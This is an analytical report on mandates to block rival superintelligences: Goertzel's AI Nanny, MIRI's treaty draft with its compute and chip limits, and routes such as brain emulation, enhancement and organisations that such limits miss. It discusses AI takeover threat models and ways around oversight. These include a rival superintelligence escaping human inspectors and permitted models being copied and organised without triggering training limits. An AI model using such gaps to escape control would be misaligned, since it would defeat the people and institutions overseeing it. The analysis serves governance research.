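# Routes to superintelligence outside the AI data centre, and what a mandate to block rivals must do about them

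## What a blocking mandate is and why it is usually written around chips

A blocking mandate is a standing authority to prevent anyone else from creating a superintelligence. A treaty body could hold it, as could a powerful AI built for the job. Some writers on AI risk argue that a single badly designed superintelligence could end human control of the future, so somebody must be able to stop every attempt. Proposals go back at least to 2011. The recent ones resemble arms-control treaties, with articles, inspectors and numerical limits, mostly on computer chips.

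The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary. He defines a superintelligence as any intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest", according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 study guide to the book. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The definition does not require a computer, so a sufficiently altered brain would count. A rival is any superintelligence built without the mandate holder's consent. A treaty body has no superintelligence of its own, so every superintelligence is its rival, including one that a member state builds in secret.

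The mandate has to meet an unusually high standard. Most observers credit the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, with keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a ban on superintelligence would fail if there were even one such exception. If this is right, a mandate that stops the most likely route but misses another would only delay superintelligence.

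### The guardian AI

A guardian AI is a powerful AI with limited goals, built to prevent catastrophes, including the emergence of rival superintelligences. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described one in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His "AI Nanny" would delay the Singularity, the runaway change he expects superhuman intelligence to bring, while people work out what kind of Singularity they want.

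Goertzel gives the Nanny a general intelligence "somewhat above the human level", perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. A gap that size would arguably satisfy Bostrom's definition, so the Nanny may itself be a superintelligence, the only one it permits. It has access to online and physical surveillance systems around the world, controls a very large force of robots, and is connected to robot factories, building automation and self-driving cars. Its makers fix its goals in advance. It must resist changing those goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence, and it must avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them. It helps to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it hands over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary. In a later paper, *Should humanity build a global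 AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), he also allows for a version that holds the Singularity off for ever.

The Nanny's blocking power comes from another goal, which is to stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from achieving the rest of its goals. This goal is very broad, and Goertzel mentions neither chips nor computing limits. He asks how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it, and answers by comparing the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. It would see what people were doing and understand where it led, whatever materials they used.

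Goertzel's argument rests on five premises: nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology; as technology advances, smaller and smaller groups can do more and more damage; humans will become less and less able to monitor that advance; an AI Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that reliably brings about a good Singularity; and a permanent or very long restraint on technology is undesirable. He calls the last premise a value judgement and the others likely but uncertain.

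Most of the dispute is over whether a Nanny would be easier to build than a fully "friendly" superintelligence. According to the wiki on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the same problems. In his own essay, Goertzel answers a stronger claim, that the Nanny would be *harder* to build. He finds this wholly implausible, because the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself, and the Nanny's makers would forbid it to do so. This doesn't answer the weaker objection, because someone still has to specify the Nanny's goals correctly, which Goertzel concedes is a tough problem without a perfect solution.

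The guardian literature's discussion of chips starts with Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "melt all GPUs". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, and GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train most AI systems. The phrase is shorthand for a pivotal act, a single action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. In the imagined case, an AI releases microscopic machines that find and melt every GPU farm and then prevent anyone from assembling a system with more than one networked GPU. Yudkowsky calls this "an unrealistic pivotal act" and uses it for that reason, since he can discuss the general idea while reassuring listeners that nobody would do this particular thing. Releasing such machines across the Earth would pose a far harder alignment problem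 (getting an AI to do what its makers intend) than the easiest pivotal act he can see.

The phrase about melting GPUs is not a plan, but it shows that GPUs are only loosely tied to the goal of blocking rivals. Yudkowsky has remarked that machines able to find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things with little extra trouble. Readers replied that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that designers could disguise an AI chip as a permitted one. In that discussion, GPUs stand for whatever a rival needs.

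### The agreement between states

A coalition of governments has no superhuman overseer, so it needs something that human inspectors can find and count. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture proposed a treaty whose main provision is a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the fullest version of such a proposal so far in November 2025.

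The draft agreement commits each party not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and to prevent others within its jurisdiction from doing so. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, governs the agreement. The Council acts by consensus, and each member holds a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council sets detailed limits, tracks chips and coordinates inspections. The body's head can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

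According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in 2026, any party may request a short-notice inspection of a covered facility, and a party under suspicion has five days to answer an inquiry. If credible evidence shows that a state or group is trying to build a superintelligence, members may use trade restrictions and sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. A state must give twelve months' notice before leaving, and in that time the others may make sure that it does not keep the means to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if alignment proves as hard as they fear.

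In this report, "the MIRI draft" means the November 2025 text, which is easily confused with an earlier one. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same numerical limits and many of the same sentences, but it creates a different institution, an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a fifteen-member Executive Council that decides mostly by majority, and a Technical Secretariat. It is also more lenient towards mid-sized training runs. A developer reports the run to the agency and may proceed if the agency has not responded within thirty days, whereas the MIRI draft requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

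No blocking mandate appears to be in force as of late 2026. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September on a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, but this was a proposal in one country's legislature. President Trump has since declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The MIRI draft cannot take effect without American consent.

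### Why chips

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before a developer trains the system, and testing afterwards may be too late. The amount of computation used in training is a rough substitute, because more capable general models have so far taken larger training runs, and a developer or inspector can estimate the size of a run in advance.

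AI hardware is currently easier to inspect than software. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, draw a great deal of power and mostly sit in large buildings, while software leaves almost nothing for an inspector to find. The chips also come from very few suppliers. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Perhaps two or three plants can run the type of production line that makes most AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines those plants require. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which is also essential.

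Each of these is a chokepoint, a scarce input that whoever controls it can withhold from everyone downstream. A would-be violator who cannot buy chips would have to reproduce the whole supply chain, which would take years and be hard to hide. The paper includes the caveat that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. A mandate that depends on the concentration of manufacturing in the mid-2020s weakens as manufacturing spreads.

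### What the limits do

The MIRI draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. It measures the power of hardware, meaning how many FLOP it can perform per second, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

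| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP in a training run | The developer must report the run, obtain the inspectors' approval and accept monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | The draft bans the run |
| 10^24 FLOP in a training run | The draft bans the run |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The chips may operate only in a declared, monitored facility |

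The ban at 10^24 FLOP falls slightly below the leading models of mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded the threshold. They chose it because they think models of that size are still safe with 2025 algorithms, and they want a margin for better ones. Developers have already published many large models that anyone can copy, and a ban on new training can't undo that. The separate limit for existing models therefore aims to stop people from improving them substantially, which is the most a treaty can do.

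The limit on clusters makes the limits on training enforceable. Suppose someone trains in secret on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that may operate without monitoring. If the chips use an 8-bit number format, which makes them about twice as fast as with 16 bits, and achieve half their peak speed, each performs about 990 trillion operations per second, equal to its 16-bit peak. The cluster then performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, the developer would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited size of 10^24 FLOP.

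Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. The treaty draft on the book's website notes that 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe. A lower limit would be safer but harder to police. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

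Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. The secret two-year run would then last about a week. The technical body can lower the limits to keep up, but only until they reach ordinary consumer machines, so the draft also restricts some AI research. Scher and colleagues say this is the part of the proposal they like least.

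### What the chip limits leave out

A developer could not evade the MIRI draft by switching to another brand of digital AI chip. Its definition of AI chips covers GPUs, Google's TPUs and other accelerators, as well as hardware designed for other purposes that can be effectively repurposed for AI. The draft measures them all in H100-equivalents, so a pod of 32 recent TPUs counts as a covered cluster. This report therefore treats all digital AI chips as part of the AI data centre. The routes outside it need few such chips, use a different kind of hardware, scatter the work across many sites, or start from a biological brain.

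Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They write that AI methods other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks, now the dominant approach) would probably need far less computation, and that "the agreement would not be robust to their success".

Bostrom's list of possible paths shows how wide the gap could be. As the reading group's guide sets it out, there are five:

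- artificial intelligence, in which programmers devise the algorithms or let a machine search for them;
- whole brain emulation, in which researchers scan a particular brain in great detail and run a software model of it;
- biological cognition, meaning better human brains, for example through genetics;
- brain-computer interfaces, which connect a living brain directly to a machine;
- networks and organisations, in which people and machines combine so that the group thinks better than its members do.

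A limit on AI training runs addresses only the first of these, and only in its present form, which needs many chips. Bostrom listed several paths to argue that having more of them makes superintelligence more likely to arrive somehow. This also makes a blocking mandate harder to fulfil, because its holder must stop every path that could lead to superintelligence while the mandate lasts.

The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, in roughly the way that humans surpass other animals. The same path can lead to more than one form. An emulated brain on fast hardware would be a speed superintelligence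 even if it never had a thought that the original person couldn't have had, and many copies working together might form a collective one. A blocker that looked only for a single quality superintelligence could miss both.

A direct route ends in a superintelligence, while an indirect route matters mainly because it speeds up another route. Human enhancement is an example of an indirect route. In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom argued that biological brains, even when enhanced, have far lower limits than machines, but that smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science and so "hasten the day when machines overtake us". He still thought it better, on balance, for more capable people to manage the transition. A mandate that forbade human enhancement because of its indirect effect would therefore close the route that Bostrom thought was perhaps the most attractive.

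## When a route falls within the mandate

Human enhancement is a hard case because almost anything that makes people or machines more capable, probably including better schools, brings a superintelligence a little closer. A mandate to prevent every such contribution would have no natural limit, so its holder needs a test for deciding which technologies to forbid, monitor or leave alone.

### The argument for closing a route

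To close a route is to forbid it and prevent anyone from following it. The case for doing so rests on five premises:

1. A single unblocked rival defeats the purpose of the mandate.
2. The route can produce a superintelligence.
3. It can do so while the mandate lasts.
4. Once a project on the route became visible, the blocker could no longer stop it in time.
5. Closing the route costs less than the risk it removes.

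In arguing against large AI training runs, Scher and colleagues defend a version of each of the five premises, although they do not list them. Any of the five may fail for other technologies.

**One rival is enough.** Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence built outside their agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange, because it would threaten everyone wherever it appeared. The strongest objection is that a late rival is much better than an early one. Yudkowsky once declined to call destroying every chip factory on Earth a pivotal act, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation and face the same problem again. A reader answered that if catastrophe would otherwise come within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give alignment researchers five to twenty times as long. That seems right, so a mandate can be worth having even if it eventually fails.

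But a mandate with gaps may not provide ten years' delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. They also doubt that the rest of the world could build adequate defences in that time, because a superintelligence might invent many kinds of weapon, and defences would fail if even one of them was too hard to defend against.

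**The route can get there.** Nobody has followed any route to its end, so this premise is always a conjecture, and a blocker that acts on conjecture will close some routes that lead nowhere. Routes that end in a living brain invite particular doubt. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on forms of superintelligence, lists the advantages of digital minds: their components could run ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster, and no skull would limit their number. But only a finished rival would prove conclusively that a route works, so the blocker has to act on less. It can still ask for more than bare possibility, such as a chain of steps that people have carried out on a small scale or can describe in physical detail.

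**It can get there in time.** Scher and colleagues set no end date for their proposed halt. They would lift it when, among other things, alignment researchers had a record of success going back years. If a mandate has no end date, almost every possible technology will arrive before it ends, so this premise rules out almost nothing. Forecasts of when a technology will arrive don't help much. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) suggested that neuroscientists might know enough to simulate the neocortex efficiently by 2004 to 2008, but they still don't.

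A blocker can make the question more manageable by holding regular reviews. At each review, it only has to ask whether waiting until the next one could leave it too late to close the route. It can put off a decision on a technology that is forty years away. But reviewers who rely on the pace of past research may underestimate a route, because a ban on chip-based AI would push money and talented people towards whatever remained legal.

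**Late intervention would fail.** Governments can't count on finding and stopping a dangerous AI software project in time, even though large projects are conspicuous and take years. An AI system's abilities are so hard to predict that an inspector who waits for the danger to appear may find it in a finished model. Scher and colleagues point out that the blocker would then have to control the machines that can run the model as well as those that can train one. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress in one step. Neither point necessarily applies to a project that has to scan a brain or wait for a child to grow up.

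**Closing the route does more good than harm.** Even if preventing human extinction outweighs every other concern, it does not justify closing every route, because closing one can itself increase the risk of extinction. Each extra prohibition gives states another reason to leave the agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a route has a 0.01 per cent chance of producing a fatal rival, and that banning it makes the agreement one percentage point more likely to collapse. If a collapse carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the ban adds 0.1 percentage points to the total risk, ten times what it removes. Scher and colleagues accept that research bans are normally a bad idea and that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. They think the danger from AI justifies both, but that does not mean a less likely route justifies them too.

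### When watching is enough

Suppose every premise holds except the one about late intervention. The blocker can then let research continue, monitor it, and act when it sees a warning sign it chose in advance. No rival appears, and people keep whatever benefits the technology brings. Closing the route would do harm without adding protection.

Real interventions succeed only some of the time. Let p be the probability that the route would produce a rival if nobody interfered, L the resulting loss, and s the probability that a watching blocker notices the project and stops it in time. Watching leaves an expected loss of (1 − s)pL. If closing the route removed the risk entirely, it would be the better policy only when

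(1 − s)pL > C − W

where C is the cost of closing and W the cost of watching. As s approaches 1, the left side shrinks to nothing and the cheaper policy wins. If p is 2 per cent and s is 90 per cent, for example, closing the route spares the world a further 0.2 per cent chance of the loss, and the extra cost has to be worth that much.

Assuming that closing a route removes the whole risk makes closing look more effective than it is, since a ban also needs someone to notice violations. A blocker that cannot detect a project cannot close the route either, unless it controls something every project needs.

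The value of s depends largely on timing. Watching works only if the lead time, from the first visible sign of a serious project to a superintelligence, is longer than the blocker needs to notice, decide and act. Scher and colleagues face this problem because they would let AI chips continue to exist. A state that openly broke the agreement could put its chips to work quickly, whereas if the members had dismantled the chips and the factories, it might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning because they want people to keep using today's AI, and they rely on verification and political will to compensate.

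A blocker can therefore sort any route by asking four questions:

- Can it reach a superintelligence, either by itself or by speeding up another route?
- How long is its lead time?
- What would an observer see, and how early?
- Is there a chokepoint?

Reach determines whether a route matters at all. Lead time and visible signs determine whether watching it can work, and a chokepoint makes it easier to close because the blocker doesn't have to find every project. A slow, conspicuous route is therefore a candidate for watching, and a fast one with a chokepoint is a candidate for closing. If a route is fast, leaves no visible signs and has no chokepoint, neither policy works well, whatever the legal wording.

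### Direct and indirect routes

The line between direct routes and indirect ones, which matter because they speed up other routes, is somewhat blurred because one superintelligence can build another. *Superintelligence 5* explains that Bostrom's speed, collective and quality forms differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but have the same "indirect reach", since each could eventually produce the others. A route to any one of the three therefore falls within a mandate to block rivals.

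The mandate need not cover everything that helps. Yudkowsky met a similar difficulty when he defined a pivotal act, an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In *Pivotal act*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, he warns against counting anything that merely contributes to a large pool with many other inputs. He compares technological development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A card that permanently stops any ace from appearing is significant, but one that makes the dealing 1 per cent faster is not.

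A blocker can apply the same standard to lead times. Suppose a direct route takes six years from its first visible sign, and the authorities need two years to find and stop a project. If enhancement makes the engineers 10 per cent more productive, they need about five and a half years, and the authorities still have time to stop them. If it makes them ten times as productive, they finish in about seven months, before the authorities can act. An indirect route belongs in the mandate when it shortens a direct route enough to defeat that route's safeguards. Even then, the blocker should first see whether it can strengthen those safeguards, because several indirect routes may shorten the same direct one.

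### Defining what the mandate forbids

A law can define superintelligence by its substrate (what it is made of or runs on) or by its capability (what it can do). Bostrom's 1998 definition uses only capability. It covers any intellect that far outperforms the most gifted humans in nearly all fields, including social skills and scientific creativity, whether it is a computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue". Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also starts from capability but considers only AI. He worries about systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans.

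A definition based on capability does not become obsolete when someone invents a new technique, because capability is what makes a rival dangerous. But an inspector can't easily apply it, especially to a system that doesn't exist yet. A definition based on substrate is easier to check but leaves gaps. Aguirre's own enforcement plan resorts to capping the amount of computing that developers may use to train AI and to run it.

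The MIRI draft combines the two approaches, a substrate test and a capability test. Scher and colleagues define AI as "a computational system" that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. They adapted this definition from Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act and admit that it may be too broad, since it could include spellcheckers. They define an artificial superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above the human level that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The capability test therefore applies only to computational systems. The promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means" extends the ban to more methods of development, but the ban still covers only computational systems.

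Nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, so the draft relies on a presumption. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the coalition assumes that the aim was superintelligence. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters (the numbers governing how information moves through a neural network) by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". A project without a training run therefore never triggers the presumption, even if its purpose is plainly to build a superintelligence.

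Scher and colleagues saw part of this problem and chose a broad definition of AI, because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent new paradigms outside it and then race ahead. They expect that a new paradigm needing fewer AI chips would force the members to update the agreement and might make enforcement much harder. The update could be slow, because the technical body's emergency power covers the computing limits and the boundaries of restricted research but not the definition of AI, and either the United States or China can veto a change to that definition. The earlier draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more flexible here, because a majority of the Council members voting can settle changes to technical definitions if 24 hours of talks bring no consensus.

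### Three test cases

The definitions give different answers for three possible rivals.

| Case | Is it a "computational system"? | Is there a training run? | Is it a superintelligence by capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emulated person running at 1,000 times human speed | Yes | Arguable | Yes, in the speed form |
| A group of genetically enhanced people | Not on an ordinary reading | No | Yes, if they far surpass the best unenhanced minds |
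| A large firm or state | Not as a whole | No | Not at present |

The emulated person would live through a year in under nine hours. Under the MIRI draft, this person is an AI because the emulation is software that thinks and plans. Whether it is also a superintelligence depends on whether one fast but otherwise ordinary mind could destroy humanity, which is far from obvious. An emulation made by copying the connections in a scanned brain would need no training run. But if the emulated person later learned Spanish, a learning method would be changing the parameters of a neural network, which fits the draft's definition of training.

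On that reading, the draft would probably cover the emulation, though partly by accident. Bostrom's 1998 estimates for matching a human brain range from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. At 1,000 times normal speed, and counting each operation as one FLOP, the emulation would pass the draft's prohibited total in between three hours and four months. It would also need at least six times the peak speed of the largest cluster that may operate without monitoring, so on AI chips it could not legally run outside a declared facility.

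**Enhanced people** fall outside the draft. A government would hardly accept that it had signed a treaty classifying its citizens as AI, even though some philosophers think the brain is literally a computational system. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence would include enhanced people once they greatly surpassed the best human brains in practically every field. But a mandate to prevent superintelligences from existing would then apply to living people, who have rights and cannot be switched off. The only tolerable version would regulate the procedures that produce such people, before anyone is born or treated, and would not apply to the people themselves.

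**The firm or state** is an example of the route that Bostrom calls networks and organisations. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research believes that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. The announcement of his talk, Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For*, gives religions, corporations, markets and democracies as examples. If he is right, a mandate based on capability would forbid much of civilisation.

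Bostrom has excluded existing organisations from his definitions of superintelligence in two ways. In 1998 he argued that companies and the scientific community are not intellects, and that they do worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book allows for a collective superintelligence, but EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives the condition that it must vastly outperform any *current* cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's firms and states are themselves current systems, so they cannot meet that condition. Aguirre likewise places superintelligence above companies and nations, as something that could supplant them.

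Human organisations also seem unlikely to pass this threshold soon. *Superintelligence 5* notes how slowly they think. A shop assistant can react to a thief as quickly as anyone, but the company itself thought about theft months or years earlier. In the discussion below the guide, one reader estimates from lists of major discoveries that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. Others reply that the easy discoveries came first. The estimate is informal, but on either explanation, adding people does not increase results in proportion. A blocker can reasonably leave this route alone, because it has a long lead time and its inputs, people and ways of communicating, offer no chokepoint.

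That judgement holds only while the members are human. Digital minds can be copied at will, and the copies may share both goals and memories, which removes much of the friction that slows a company. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing AI models, and its definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes techniques, such as prompting, that do not change a model's parameters. Someone could therefore try to organise many copies of a permitted model into something much more capable without starting a training run. The result would be a computational system, so the general ban would apply if it became dangerous enough, but the training limits would give no warning. Scher and colleagues say controls on running AI would have to be more invasive than their controls on training. Aguirre's caps on the computation used to run AI address this gap more directly.

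### Rivals that are also remedies

Yudkowsky originally used "pivotal" for events that would make an enormous difference to the long-term future, whether good or bad. By late 2021, researchers were using it only for the good ones, and Arbital now lists "existential catastrophes" separately. The potential pivotal acts include strong human enhancement, provided that the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones, and a limited AI that can upload people and run the emulations at speeds closer to an AI's. The catastrophes include an extremely detailed scan of a human brain that reveals its main algorithms and quickly leads to an AI with the wrong values. Uploading also needs a detailed scan, so the same laboratory work could lead to either outcome.

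In Yudkowsky's example, an AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each could do a century of work on alignment in under four days. The researchers would no longer have to rush, though he does not claim that this would save the world, since they might still fail. A secret project that ran fifty weapons designers at the same speed would be what the mandate exists to prevent, but no definition based on substrate or capability distinguishes the two groups.

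*TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in Bostrom's book, also shows cognitive enhancement as both a risk and a protection. It is a risk because it is a path to superintelligence, and a protection because smarter people might solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes creating enhanced minds before human-level AI as a safety measure.

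One solution is to replace the ban with a licence. A rival is a superintelligence built without the mandate holder's consent, so the holder could approve and supervise an uploading project. It would then matter a great deal who the holder is. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* argues that every known pivotal act, including uploading a person, eventually has to produce some powerful controlling structure. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have to agree on whose researchers to upload and what those researchers could do afterwards. Either might see the other's proposal as a bid for control. If they could not agree, the ban would stay in place, and the mandate would have blocked one of the ways it could end.

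### Why the holder's own progress matters

A treaty body of the kind MIRI proposes holds back AI, the technology that could do most to strengthen its inspectors. They may get better tools, such as tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips, but they will not get a much more capable AI. Meanwhile brain science, genetics and other kinds of computing continue to advance, and lead times get shorter. So a route that is safe to leave open and monitor when the treaty begins may need to be closed later.

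Suppose a route has a lead time of ten years, which halves every decade. A treaty body that always needs three years to find and stop a project can rely on watching for about seventeen years, after which projects finish before it can act. A guardian AI that starts with the same three-year delay but halves it every decade stays ahead indefinitely, so it can leave the route open.

Improvement also weakens the premise that one rival is enough. A new superintelligence that faced only human inspectors might quickly escape their control. A guardian with a long head start and far greater resources might contain it or shut it down before it caught up. This helps explain why Goertzel could describe his Nanny's task in general terms, without listing forbidden technologies.

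This freedom lasts only while the guardian stays ahead of improving rivals, which it can do only by improving itself. Goertzel's design rules out rapid self-improvement, so a guardian that follows it may gradually lose its large initial lead and then have to close routes much as a treaty body would. Superior intelligence may also help little where attack is much easier than defence. If a weaker rival could release an engineered pathogen before the guardian noticed, the guardian would have to prevent that rival from existing.

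## Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a working software copy of a scanned brain. Emulating a human brain would produce a human-level mind without anyone having to design one. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, and a human emulation is probably decades away. The route matters to a blocking mandate because most of the work happens in microscopy laboratories, where limits on AI training don't apply.

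Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the technical requirements in a 2008 roadmap, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since. The report follows the roadmap in separating emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the outputs of what it models by any available means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes to a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

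### From tissue to a running model

The work usually starts with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The images are sharp enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells it to up to twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. Expanded tissue also takes up dyes that mark particular proteins, information that electron microscope images mostly lack.

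Software then follows each neuron from image to image to build a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or fuses two into one, and human proofreaders have to find the mistakes. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that checking a fruit fly neuron typically takes 20 to 30 minutes. A mouse neuron, which is far larger and has more branches, typically takes 40 hours or more.

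A connectome is only a wiring diagram. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a matrix A, where A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i and can carry a minus sign if neuron j inhibits its targets. A working model also needs the strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each neuron, which the matrix doesn't contain. The simplest remedy is to set every connection's strength to g × A_ij, with one constant g for the entire brain, and to give every neuron the same rule: add up the inputs, let the total leak away over time, and fire when it reaches a threshold. More realistic models divide each neuron into compartments and track the flow of ions through its membrane, which adds many more unknowns.

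Researchers estimate the unknowns by fitting the model to recordings of living neurons, made with electrodes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active. They adjust the model until its neurons behave like the recorded ones. Then they test it against recordings they kept out of the fitting, or connect it to a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. A harder test is to switch the same neuron on or off in both the animal and the model and see whether they respond alike.

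The bottleneck is now finding out how each neuron and synapse behaves. According to a three-page summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a lack of experimental data is the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The usual example is the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Scientists have had its connectome since 1986, yet no one has emulated it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's head neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

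Critics take the failure to emulate the worm as evidence that emulation doesn't work. Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record, since a crawling worm's head swings almost twice its own width every second and software loses track of the neurons. The failure is probably due more to missing data than to the method. Still, the worm's complete wiring diagram has existed for forty years without anyone being able to build a working emulation from it.

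### How far the work has got

The table shows the state of the field for five animals. Most of the information comes from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten complete connectomes | About half the neurons | Crawling and simple sensing |
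| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Several whole brains imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Single circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete brains of both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | Up to a million neurons | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Tiny samples in patients | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

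Mapping has moved quickly in 2026. In September, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announced the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* had reported a similar map in June. The zebrafish should come next. Annotators on a project at Janelia, an American research campus, are spending about 35 person-years proofreading one larva's roughly 140,000 neurons, whose activity the team recorded while the fish was alive. Januszewski and Jain say a preliminary version of such a dataset, combining wiring with activity, is already public, but the human brain remains out of reach.

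The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. For mice, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that a billion dollars would buy a mouse connectome if the full cost fell to $10 per neuron, but that a human connectome for the same sum would require a cost of one cent per neuron.

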